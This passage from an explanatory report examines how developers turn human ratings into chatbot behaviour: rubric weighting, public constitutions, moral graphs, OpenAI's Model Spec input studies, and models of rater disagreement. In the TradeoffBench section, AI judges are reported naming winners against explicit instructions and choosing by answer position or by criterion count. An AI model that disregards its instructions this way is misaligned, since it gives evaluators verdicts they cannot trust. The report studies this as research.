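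Pan and colleagues give a precise condition for when a list of criteria is enough to decide a comparison. For each criterion k, let xₖ be +1 if answer A is better, −1 if answer B is better, and 0 if they are equal. Let wₖ be the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. The list supports a verdict for A only if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0 for every permitted set of weights

It supports B only if the sum is negative for every permitted set. Otherwise, a rater or AI judge who picks a winner has added their own trade-off rule.

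In the example of the student asking how to get to campus, let A be the reply with two travel options and B the reply with one. Suppose the rubric permits the two sets of weights below and any weights in between.

| Criterion | Better reply | xₖ | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers two ways to travel | A | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about the price | A | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
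| Settles on a single recommendation | B | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Stays within twelve words | B | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Weighted sum | | | +0.40 | −0.40 |

If s is the total weight on the first two criteria, the sum is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. A wins when s is more than half, and B wins when it is less. Because s can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the rubric does not determine a winner, even though nobody disputes any of the scores. If the developers required s to be at least 0.6, the sum could not fall below 0.2 and A would win.

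The same thing happens when the criteria lie at different levels. Suppose all raters agree that the polished answer about the cheating partner has the better tone and is less likely to cause harm, and that the candid answer is more honest. The polished answer wins unless honesty gets more than half the weight. The tone rater and the honesty rater can therefore fill in identical forms and still choose different answers, as some of MultiPref's raters did. The level mismatch remains, but it now lies in how raters weigh the criteria rather than in what they mean by "better".

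Equal weights make the result depend on how many criteria the developers happen to list at each level, so they aren't neutral. If tone, format, length, harm and honesty each get one line, the three surface qualities have 60% of the weight.

### How AI judges handle conflicting criteria

Developers increasingly use AI models to apply rubrics. Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to find out what these judges do when a rubric does not determine which answer is better. The test used simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion, and its five criteria covered correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. The criteria conflicted in 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs of answers.

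In the main experiment, the judges received a list of which answer had won each criterion, so they did not need to read the answers. They were told to call a pair undecided if the criteria conflicted, and not to invent weights or go by the majority of criteria. Without step-by-step reasoning, six open-weight models correctly judged every pair that had no conflict, but they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts.

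Some of these choices had little to do with the criteria. When the team swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81% rate, chose the same position both times in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. Across all six models, judges chose the same answer in both orders in 577 cases. In every case, that answer had won more criteria, even though the instructions had explicitly ruled that out as a reason. Judges that count criteria this way would favour whichever level has the longest list.

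Reasoning before answering almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. In a further test, three models that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. Many real rubrics have no rule for trade-offs, and the problem is harder to avoid with them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read 200 pairs of conflicting answers in both orders, giving 400 judgements. With an explicit rule, it never named a winner. Without one, it named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those cases (29.8% of the 400) it gave no trade-off to justify the choice. The two versions also required different output formats, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

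An explicit rule also can't make a judge score the answers as people would. The team tested four reasoning models on 23 pairs from MultiPref for which all four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. The team again told the models not to name a winner when criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named one in 16 of 45 valid judgements, and another model did so in 35 of 46. Every verdict followed correctly from the model's own scores, but those scores didn't show the conflict that the human raters had seen. The team's separate audit of MultiPref found that human raters also have difficulty matching each other's scores.

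Asking about one criterion at a time doesn't seem to help AI judges much either. Mikhailov and colleagues compared having judges assess all five criteria at once with having them assess each one separately. Separating the criteria made little difference on average to how well the judges matched human preferences, and it made all twelve judges worse when they also had to give reasons.

### Writing a trade-off rule

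Developers can add a trade-off rule without specifying exact weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared answers on task performance, communication style, adaptiveness and trust (including safety), then chose an overall winner. The strict rule from the team's MultiPref audit, which gives no winner when criteria conflict, produced a winner in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Among those the rater did not call a tie, the rule's winner differed from the rater's overall choice in 0.9%.

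The team then required each weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. An answer that wins three criteria and loses one is now clearly better, because the three wins weigh at least 0.6 in total and the loss at most 0.4. If an answer wins two, loses one and ties on the last, the two wins might weigh only 0.4 in total, the same as the loss, so the pair stays undecided. This rule settled another 756 comparisons, but 3.9% of the new verdicts contradicted the rater.

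A third version protected safety by letting the trust criterion weigh as much as 0.55 and lowering the minimum weight for every criterion to 0.1. An answer that won the other three criteria but lost on trust could then lose 0.45 to 0.55, so it no longer counted as the winner under the rule. Of the 756 extra verdicts, 518 remained and 238 became undecided again. The rule's verdicts also contradicted raters 14 fewer times.

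A range of weights is a useful way to write down a priority between levels, because it lets developers settle the trade-offs they are sure about and send the rest to people. But it can't express every priority. Some developers would want an absolute ban on dangerous instructions, however good the answer is otherwise, and no weighted sum with limits like these would provide one. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules. A rule that contradicts a rater isn't necessarily wrong, since under extension the developers may want it to overrule her.

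### Preferences that written criteria miss

More fundamentally, people may care about things that nobody can put into a guideline. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* estimates how much of people's preferences can be predicted from written criteria in seven fields: coding, maths, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Instead of hiring raters, the researchers collected 317 million real-world judgements, such as upvotes, prizes and decisions to accept a paper.

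They used AI to search for criteria that would predict these judgements, and had AI judges score each text on them. They then compared predictions based on those scores with a full model that had also learned directly from the texts and their outcomes. Accuracy here is the chance of ranking a preferred text above a non-preferred one, so guessing would score 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. The criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing.

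The gaps were largest in peer review and creative writing, where written criteria missed 34% to 39% of the predictable preference. In coding, maths, journalism and law, the criteria captured at least 85% overall, although they missed up to 28% in some coding tasks and 26% in some maths tasks. Written criteria such as misdirection also captured about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes for jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

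Written criteria generally captured less of what was predictable when more people took part in a decision. They did best when experts picked a few winners and worst when large communities voted. For academic papers, they captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. The researchers link this to knowledge that a community shares but cannot state. A level mismatch could be another reason, since people who judge different things may not follow any one list of criteria, but the study did not test this.

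The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations. For the short stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. Better wording, stronger AI judges and other ways of combining the scores did not close the gaps. Two people who read texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

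Even so, the gaps are only an indirect measure of what raters cannot express. The full model can learn any feature of a text that predicts its success, even one unrelated to quality. Controlling for such features lowered the model's accuracy on the short stories by about 0.05. The researchers avoid claiming that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge. An AI judge may also apply a criterion less well than a person would. The study did not have people compare chatbot answers, and most chatbot requests are probably easier to write guidelines for than a short story is.

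The results suggest that making raters follow a written list can lose useful information. When the two models disagreed about which of several papers people would cite most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the one based on written criteria. A rater who prefers an answer for a good reason that is missing from the form has to ignore that reason or record it under a criterion it doesn't fit.

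### Consistent raters and the right level

All three raters might choose the polished answer under a guideline to judge tone, and the candid one under a guideline to judge honesty. They would agree perfectly either way, so the developer can't use agreement to decide between the guidelines.

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, makes a similar distinction between reliability and validity in a study of AI raters. Language models placed political parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to 10. Adding written definitions of the scales reduced the average gap between two models from 2.81 points to 2.50, and a panel of nine models agreed closely. But the models were trained on overlapping data, so they could all share the same bias. Gara stresses that no statistic based only on the models' scores could reveal such a bias, and that the method still needs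 checking against human judgements.

The models disagreed most over whether certain parties supported the foundations of the state. Some parties had helped to overthrow one regime and were now defending its successor. The models agreed on the facts but not on which regime counted. Gara argues that no sharper definition can remove this disagreement, because choosing the regime is a political judgement. A definition could name the regime to use, and the models would presumably agree more, but only because whoever wrote the definition had made the political judgement for them.

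Guidelines for chatbot raters involve the same kind of choice. A developer can specify that honesty towards the user comes before the risk to a friendship, and good training may get most raters to apply that rule. Their consistency would show that they understood the rule, but not that honesty should come first. Coyne's proposal to handle each quality separately has the same problem, since somebody still has to decide what happens when the qualities conflict. Coyne replies that any method of producing a single score requires this decision, and that the three roles apply here too: developers can make the decision themselves, look for evidence about it, or authorize representatives of the public to make it.

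## Collecting values directly

The people who write guidelines choose the level of abstraction and decide how to make trade-offs between levels. Developers could instead ask people what they value and use the answers to decide how a chatbot should behave. If everyone did answer at the level of values, there would be no mismatch between levels to correct.

### The argument against pooling preferences

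In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong thing to collect. The usual approach, which they call "preferentist", assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that an AI system will be safe if it follows the preferences of one or more people. They would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

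Many jobs already work like this. A doctor keeps a patient's secrets because the profession requires it, without first asking what other people prefer. If a user asked whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating, developers would consider what a good adviser owes the user, and perhaps the friend. A rater who chose the polished answer for its tone would tell them little about those obligations. Smart and colleagues take up this critique and add that current training methods treat people's preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

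Stakeholders still need a procedure for agreeing on role standards, because they may disagree about honesty and kindness just as raters do. Two experiments were attempts to provide one.

### A constitution from public votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252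 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not meet, 275 statements remained.

To choose between these, the team used a measure called **group-aware consensus**. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score is then

P(agree in the first group) × P(agree in the second group)

Suppose the larger group contains 65% of participants. A statement supported by everyone in that group and 60% of the smaller group has 86% support overall but scores only 0.60. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have made it into the constitution.

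*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups but gives no special protection to a minority spread across both.

The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models differed by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. However, the researchers call this measure "harmfulness" in one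 part of the paper and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

People who were asked for principles did not always give values. The public constitution contains at least one principle at each level used in this report (the paper does not use these levels). "Clear and concise answers" is about the surface, avoiding injury to a human being is about consequences, and being "as unbiased and objective as possible" is a value.

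In standard Constitutional AI, a language model compares each pair of answers against one principle drawn at random from the list. Suppose 60% of the principles relevant to the friend question concern tone or harm and favour the polished answer, while 40% concern honesty and favour the candid one. The model will then choose the polished answer about 60% of the time, and the reward model will learn from that mixture. The result therefore depends on the share of principles at each level instead of the share of raters. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates partly to avoid giving an idea extra weight by accident, but they also gave equal weight to statements that people probably cared about to different degrees. They acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

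### Values from interviews about cases

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) doubt that votes on such statements reveal values at all. The public vote produced statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Two people can both approve "The AI should always do the right thing" even if they share no values.

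Their alternative starts from what people pay attention to when they make a choice, leaving out merely practical considerations. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it allows intimate conversation. Only the second consideration reflects a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour.

The team recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider. If they replied with a slogan, it asked about a choice they had made, or what someone they admired would have paid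 attention to. It summarised their answers on a **values card**, which they could edit. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

The cards are much more specific than a word like "honesty". The paper gives three that could all be called honesty: matching claims to the strength of the evidence, choosing words the listener won't misread, and speaking from the heart even when it is hard. On the friend question, the first might support caution, since the user could be wrong about the affair, while the third would support the candid answer. Two raters judging honesty could therefore disagree because they mean different things by it.

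Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Participants read three stories each and said whether the character had become wiser, meaning that the new value made the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what really mattered about it or by balancing it with something else. If most participants thought the character had become wiser, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting **moral graph** had 85 values and 100 arrows.

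The team used PageRank, a formula designed to rank web pages, to find the best value for a context. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values point to it. Suppose participants judge candour wiser than politeness, and tactful candour wiser than candour. Tactful candour then gets some credit from the first judgement as well as the second, whereas a simple vote count would credit it only for the second.

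Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. A similar share felt well represented. The team also ran two Polis votes with comparable samples, and the moral graph did better on every relevant survey question.

There is less evidence that the values at the top are wiser. With 500 people reading three stories each, each arrow received an average of at most 15 votes. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and readers might have found a story for the opposite change just as convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how much a good story can sway people.

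They report that the values of people with relevant experience rose to the top. The evidence is one card, "Informed Autonomy", which was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It came up in about 13 of the 60 interviews with them (22%). As more people took part, the card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the order by direct votes.

The team also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. The team takes this as a sign that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework.

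The paper did not test a model trained on the graph, although the team was working on one. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey covering several such experiments, developers have explored public input but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

### From rankings to rules

OpenAI has come closest to using public input in a working document. Its Model Spec is a long public description of how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Spec.

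A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also warns that its ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the written principles.

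The team tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, inferring from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read every response if many more people take part.

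OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy and practical limits, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Some of their reasons concerned effects that participants could not see. A person comparing two answers to one political request is unlikely to consider what would happen if a campaign sent the same request a million times. The company therefore added judgements about large-scale consequences after the study had collected judgements about single answers.

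No one asked the participants whether they agreed with the final rules. OpenAI accepts that it may have misinterpreted what they meant, and that the only way to be sure is to ask them.

The same study also collected criteria, which OpenAI released in January 2026. Participants who had ranked the answers to a prompt then rated six possible criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt.

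These criteria also mix levels of abstraction. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the short list includes simple analogies, a neutral tone, cited facts, and a mention of how the practice affects gender equality. But the mixture is now visible, so a developer can remove the criterion about analogies and see whether the ranking of answers changes, which is impossible when raters only vote.

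### Starting from decided cases

Courts often settle a case without agreeing on a general theory, and later courts treat the decision as a precedent. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes something similar for AI. Researchers would collect questions that people might ask a chatbot in some field and hold workshops where experts identify the features that matter. A language model would then generate variations on the questions, and members of the public would judge how the chatbot should respond. The judged cases could guide its behaviour directly or help people work out a policy.

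*Case Law Grounding* (2023) applies the idea to individual decisions. A person or AI model retrieves similar past cases, selects the ones that apply, and judges the new case by them instead of starting from an abstract guideline.

An advantage of using cases as precedents is that people can agree on a case for different reasons. One rater might prefer the candid answer because it is honest, another because the friend would be better off knowing, and both could accept it as a precedent. The disagreement returns when someone has to decide which later cases are similar. A later user might ask whether to tell a friend that her published novel is bad. The precedent applies if the reason for it was honesty, but it may not if the reason was the friend's welfare, because she can do little about the novel now. Raters who judged at different levels would therefore extend the same precedent to different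 cases.

The choice of cases also matters. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. An example in which honesty and kindness lead to the same answer does not show which should take priority when they conflict.

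### Whether agreed principles lead to agreed answers

Deriving behaviour from values works only if people who accept the same principles would also choose the same answers. Political surveys give reason to doubt this, since near-unanimous support for a principle often disappears when people judge a particular case. Huang and colleagues raise the same possibility for their constitution, but their experiment could not test it because the team hired other raters, not the people who voted on the principles, to compare the trained models' answers.

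The public constitution stresses objectivity, and the model trained on it declined to give opinions on political questions more often than the other model did. As a result, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion across the political spectrum. Participants may have wanted a chatbot that withholds political opinions, but a developer reading "unbiased and objective" could also have expected one that reflected every side.

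*CoVal* comes closer to a test with people. Hitzig and colleagues scored each answer by how well it met the crowd's criteria, then checked whether the scores put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd's overall ranking. For the original answers, the order matched 61% of the time with the full list of criteria and 58% with the short one, compared with 50% for guessing. The people who supplied the criteria had just read the answers, so general principles written without seeing any answers would probably do worse.

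The scores did better in a follow-up study with 982 people and new answers to 140 prompts, matching the crowd's order for about 75% of pairs. However, the three answers to each prompt were now an existing favourite and two rewrites of it, one designed to meet more of the criteria. The original answers had expressed different views of how to respond, which is closer to what happens when principles conflict. The better-scoring answer also won only a little over 60% of individual choices in the follow-up. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because if people split 65 to 35 on a pair, no single score can agree with more than 65% of them.

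The evidence is more direct for AI judges. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) took lists of principles that language models had inferred from three preference datasets and applied each list in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, it applied each principle separately, and the answer favoured by most principles was chosen. The two methods agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78.4%.

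Part of the problem is the missing trade-off rule for combining principles, but single principles were also ambiguous. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0% of the time. Agreement within a single model was 80.5%, which means that much of the disagreement does not come from different models interpreting principles differently. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. Their results concern AI judges, and human judges could be more or less consistent.

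More precise principles may help. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises instructions such as choosing the "most worthwhile" response, and borrows a remedy from law. It keeps a rule's wording fixed, tells a panel of AI judges how to interpret it, and uses entropy to measure whether their verdicts become less divided. For a yes-or-no verdict, entropy is 1 bit if the panel splits evenly, 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10, and 0 if it is unanimous. Like other measures of agreement, entropy doesn't show whether the judges read the rule as the public meant it.

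### What each kind of question leaves out

If developers ask the tone, harm and honesty raters only about their values, all three may endorse the same principles. The developers then don't learn how each rater interprets those principles or prioritizes them when they conflict.

Methods that collect values directly also lose factual knowledge. The harm rater may have seen blunt advice end a friendship. An interview designed to filter out practical considerations might record that he values lasting friendships but leave out his estimate of the risk, which could be wrong but could also be the most useful thing he knows.

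Now suppose the developers ask only which answer is better. They learn that two of the three raters prefer the polished one. The votes already reflect all three raters' trade-offs and predictions, but the developers still do not know how to answer the next prompt, because the same votes fit a rule to be gentle, a rule to avoid encouraging risky confrontations, and a rule to leave decisions to the user. If the next user asks how to tell a friend that she has been drinking too much, those rules may lead to different answers. OpenAI's researchers faced this problem whenever they turned a set of rankings into a change to the Spec.

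Losing the reasons behind people's judgments matters more when a chatbot will face prompts unlike the ones they judged. For style, developers can probably rely on votes on answers alone, because people recognise writing they like more easily than they can describe it. For a rule about political persuasion, a few thousand votes on single answers would miss most of the important considerations.

The obvious response is to ask people for both criteria and rankings, as *CoVal* does for each prompt. But *CoVal* doesn't show people where the two conflict and ask which they would change. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants see examples of a model's behaviour before they vote on principles, and discuss the principles with each other. That would take longer than choosing the better of two answers. In the moral graph study, the typical participant needed 15 minutes to discuss one question.

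## Inferring each rater's level from the data

Developers can also let raters judge however they like, then infer from the ratings what each person was judging. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators. Early models assume that each item has one true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong. Later models predict each annotator's labels separately, or describe each annotator by a set of numbers learned from their past labels. The cause of a level mismatch lies partly in the task, and Xu and Jurgens find that these models rarely represent causes of that kind, such as ambiguous instructions.

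### Several rankings instead of one

A **mixture model** assumes that ratings come from several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and estimates the scores and the groups' sizes together. A group could correspond to a level of judgement that a rater uses for one prompt but not the next, rather than to a fixed set of people.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the groups' sizes depend on the prompt. They took an existing reward model, left it unchanged, and added several small scoring "heads" and a router, which reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. Suppose there are two heads, one that has come to score style and one that has come to score honesty. Training on the friend question would go like this:

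1. The router gives the style head a weight of 0.6 and the honesty head 0.4.
2. Each head predicts the vote with the Bradley–Terry formula. Say the style head gives the polished answer a 90% chance of winning and the honesty head gives it 20%.
3. The model combines the predictions: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.
4. If the recorded vote was for the polished answer, the penalty is −ln 0.62, or 0.48. Training reduces it by adjusting the heads according to how much each contributed to the prediction. The style head gets 0.54/0.62, or 87%, of the credit. If the vote had been for the candid answer, the honesty head would have got 84%.
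5. Training repeats this across the dataset, with an extra penalty that discourages the router from giving one head all the weight.

A head can specialise in style without anyone assigning it that role. If it happens to predict some votes slightly better than the other heads do, it gets most of the adjustment from those votes and so specialises in them.

In a second stage, the team trained the router on a small number of examples that also described what the user wanted. For each example, the team multiplied each head's weight by exp(−penalty/temperature), rescaled the weights to sum to 1, and trained the router to reproduce the new weights. With a temperature of 1, a vote for the polished answer would change the weights above from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.87 and 0.13.

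The main tests used human ratings but did not track individual raters. HelpSteer2's raters had scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues turned the scores on each criterion into separate votes, removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, and mixed the remaining votes without labelling them by criterion. This imitates a level mismatch quite well, because the same pair gets contradictory votes and the question behind each vote is missing, but the researchers created the hidden groups themselves.

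The full method predicted 78.3% of held-out HelpSteer2 votes, averaged over the five criteria, compared with 76.3% for a single ranking. It did better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but worse on complexity and verbosity. The gain was much larger on RPR, a dataset with criteria such as clarity, scientific rigour and humour, where accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%. A simpler mixture that ignored the prompt reached 78.4% on RPR, so most of the gain came from using several rankings instead of one. When the team trained on a large general dataset and tested on RPR, the advantage over a single ranking shrank to about one percentage point.

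*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fitted a mixture of rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. One ranking, which accounted for 59% of comparisons, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status. A third accounted for the remaining 15%. These look like real differences in values that a pooled ranking would hide. The percentages are shares of comparisons rather than people, so one person may have followed more than one ranking.

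Most of the study examines language models' choices, where the method also found several rankings on questions of fact. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third by size, and another placed it 41st. These rankings reflect inconsistent answers about Denver rather than different values or levels, so finding several rankings in a dataset does not by itself show what they represent. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four hidden rankings well but did poorly with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the rankings the method finds in real data.

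Comparisons of two answers may also contain too little information to identify the groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) addresses this problem by collecting richer responses. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Anonymous votes on pairs cannot distinguish these two populations, but full rankings can, because all raters in the first population put B in the middle and all raters in the second put C there.

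### Weights for individual raters

If developers know which ratings came from the same person, they can estimate what matters to each rater. Let xₖ be how far answer A leads answer B on feature k, and let wₖ be the weight a particular rater gives that feature. A common model is

P(the rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Suppose the polished answer leads by 1 on tone and trails by 1 on honesty. A rater with weights of 1.5 for tone and 0.5 for honesty would choose it 73% of the time, compared with 27% for a rater with those weights swapped.

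In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in preference data without listing them in advance. On the Community Alignment dataset, they then learned separate weights for each annotator on the more subjective features, which improved predictions of people's preferences.

Most raters judge too few pairs for anyone to estimate their weights precisely. Many methods therefore pull each rater's estimates towards those of the whole group, which Xu and Jurgens call partial pooling. This usually helps, but it would make a lone honesty rater look more like everyone else. With very little data, the estimates can be poor, as may have happened when Pan and colleagues estimated weights for MultiPref's raters.

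A weighted sum of features may also be the wrong model. A rater who rejects any dishonest answer, however well written, does not trade honesty against tone at a fixed rate. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming fixed weights when people do not use them can lead to wrong conclusions about which criteria matter. On its real-world datasets, much of the variation in overall judgements could not be explained by any function of the criteria scores.

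*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* infers the safety policy that each annotator seems to follow. It uses only their labels, because annotators' explanations take time to collect and often don't reflect how they actually decided. The aim is to separate causes of disagreement that need different responses. Mistakes call for quality control, an ambiguous policy needs clarifying, and different views of safety call for deliberation about whose views to include.

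A cheaper option is to have a language model guess the reasons. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), GPT-4o looks at human choices and picks the features, such as style, tone or harmlessness, that probably led to them. But a model can produce a plausible reason for any vote, even one the rater cast carelessly.

A low weight on honesty can mean that the rater thought about honesty and cared little about it, or that the rater never thought about it. None of these methods can distinguish the two cases.

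### Predicting how widely scores will vary

A reward model can also learn which answers divide people without identifying any groups. *Diverging Preferences* does this by extending distributional preference learning. In the version with a mean μ and standard deviation σ for each answer, the difference between two answers' scores follows a normal curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

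where ρ is higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted shares of each verdict are close to the shares among human raters.

For example, if two answers have equal means, ρ is 0, and both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both standard deviations are 1, only 28% will call a tie, and 14% will significantly prefer each answer. An ordinary reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

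Another version, used only for HelpSteer2, predicts the share of raters who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It treats an answer as divisive if scores at both extremes are likely.

On two datasets labeled by human raters, both versions identified strongly divided pairs better than standard models did. On HelpSteer2, the version that predicts scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.488 for a standard model, where 0.5 is guessing. On MultiPref, the version with a mean and standard deviation reached 0.615, compared with 0.458. Part of the gain comes from the standard models doing worse than guessing, and a score of 0.648 means the model would rank a divided pair above an undivided one only about 65% of the time.

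The new models predicted people's choices about as accurately as standard ones, so a developer could use them to find pairs that need more attention. They would not explain why raters disagree, because a wide range could mean either that raters have different values or that they are judging at different levels.

### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what different kinds of rating can show about disagreement. For one pair of answers, count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. They define three quantities:

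- μ is the average preference, so the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2.
- τ is **persistent disagreement**. Each rater has an average vote, the one they would give if they judged the pair many times, and τ is the variance of these averages across raters.
- α is how often raters have no preference for either answer, perhaps because they see a tie or cannot compare the two.

If a form requires everyone to choose and does not link ratings to raters, the votes determine μ but not τ or α, unless the vote is unanimous. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ and α can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If a population splits two to one on the friend question, μ is 1/3, so persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 8/9, and up to two-thirds of the responses could be hidden ties. More votes of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

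The table shows three populations that all split 50–50.

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself when asked again | τ | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A or B at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

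Repeat ratings separate the fixed opponents from the other two populations. If Y₁ and Y₂ are one rater's votes on two occasions, then

τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = (average of Y₁ × Y₂) − μ²

For the fixed opponents, the two votes always match, so their product is always 1 and τ is 1. For raters who choose at random, matches and mismatches are equally common, so the average product is 0 and so is τ. An equivalent formula is easier to use:

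chance that two raters disagree − chance that one rater disagrees with herself = τ/2

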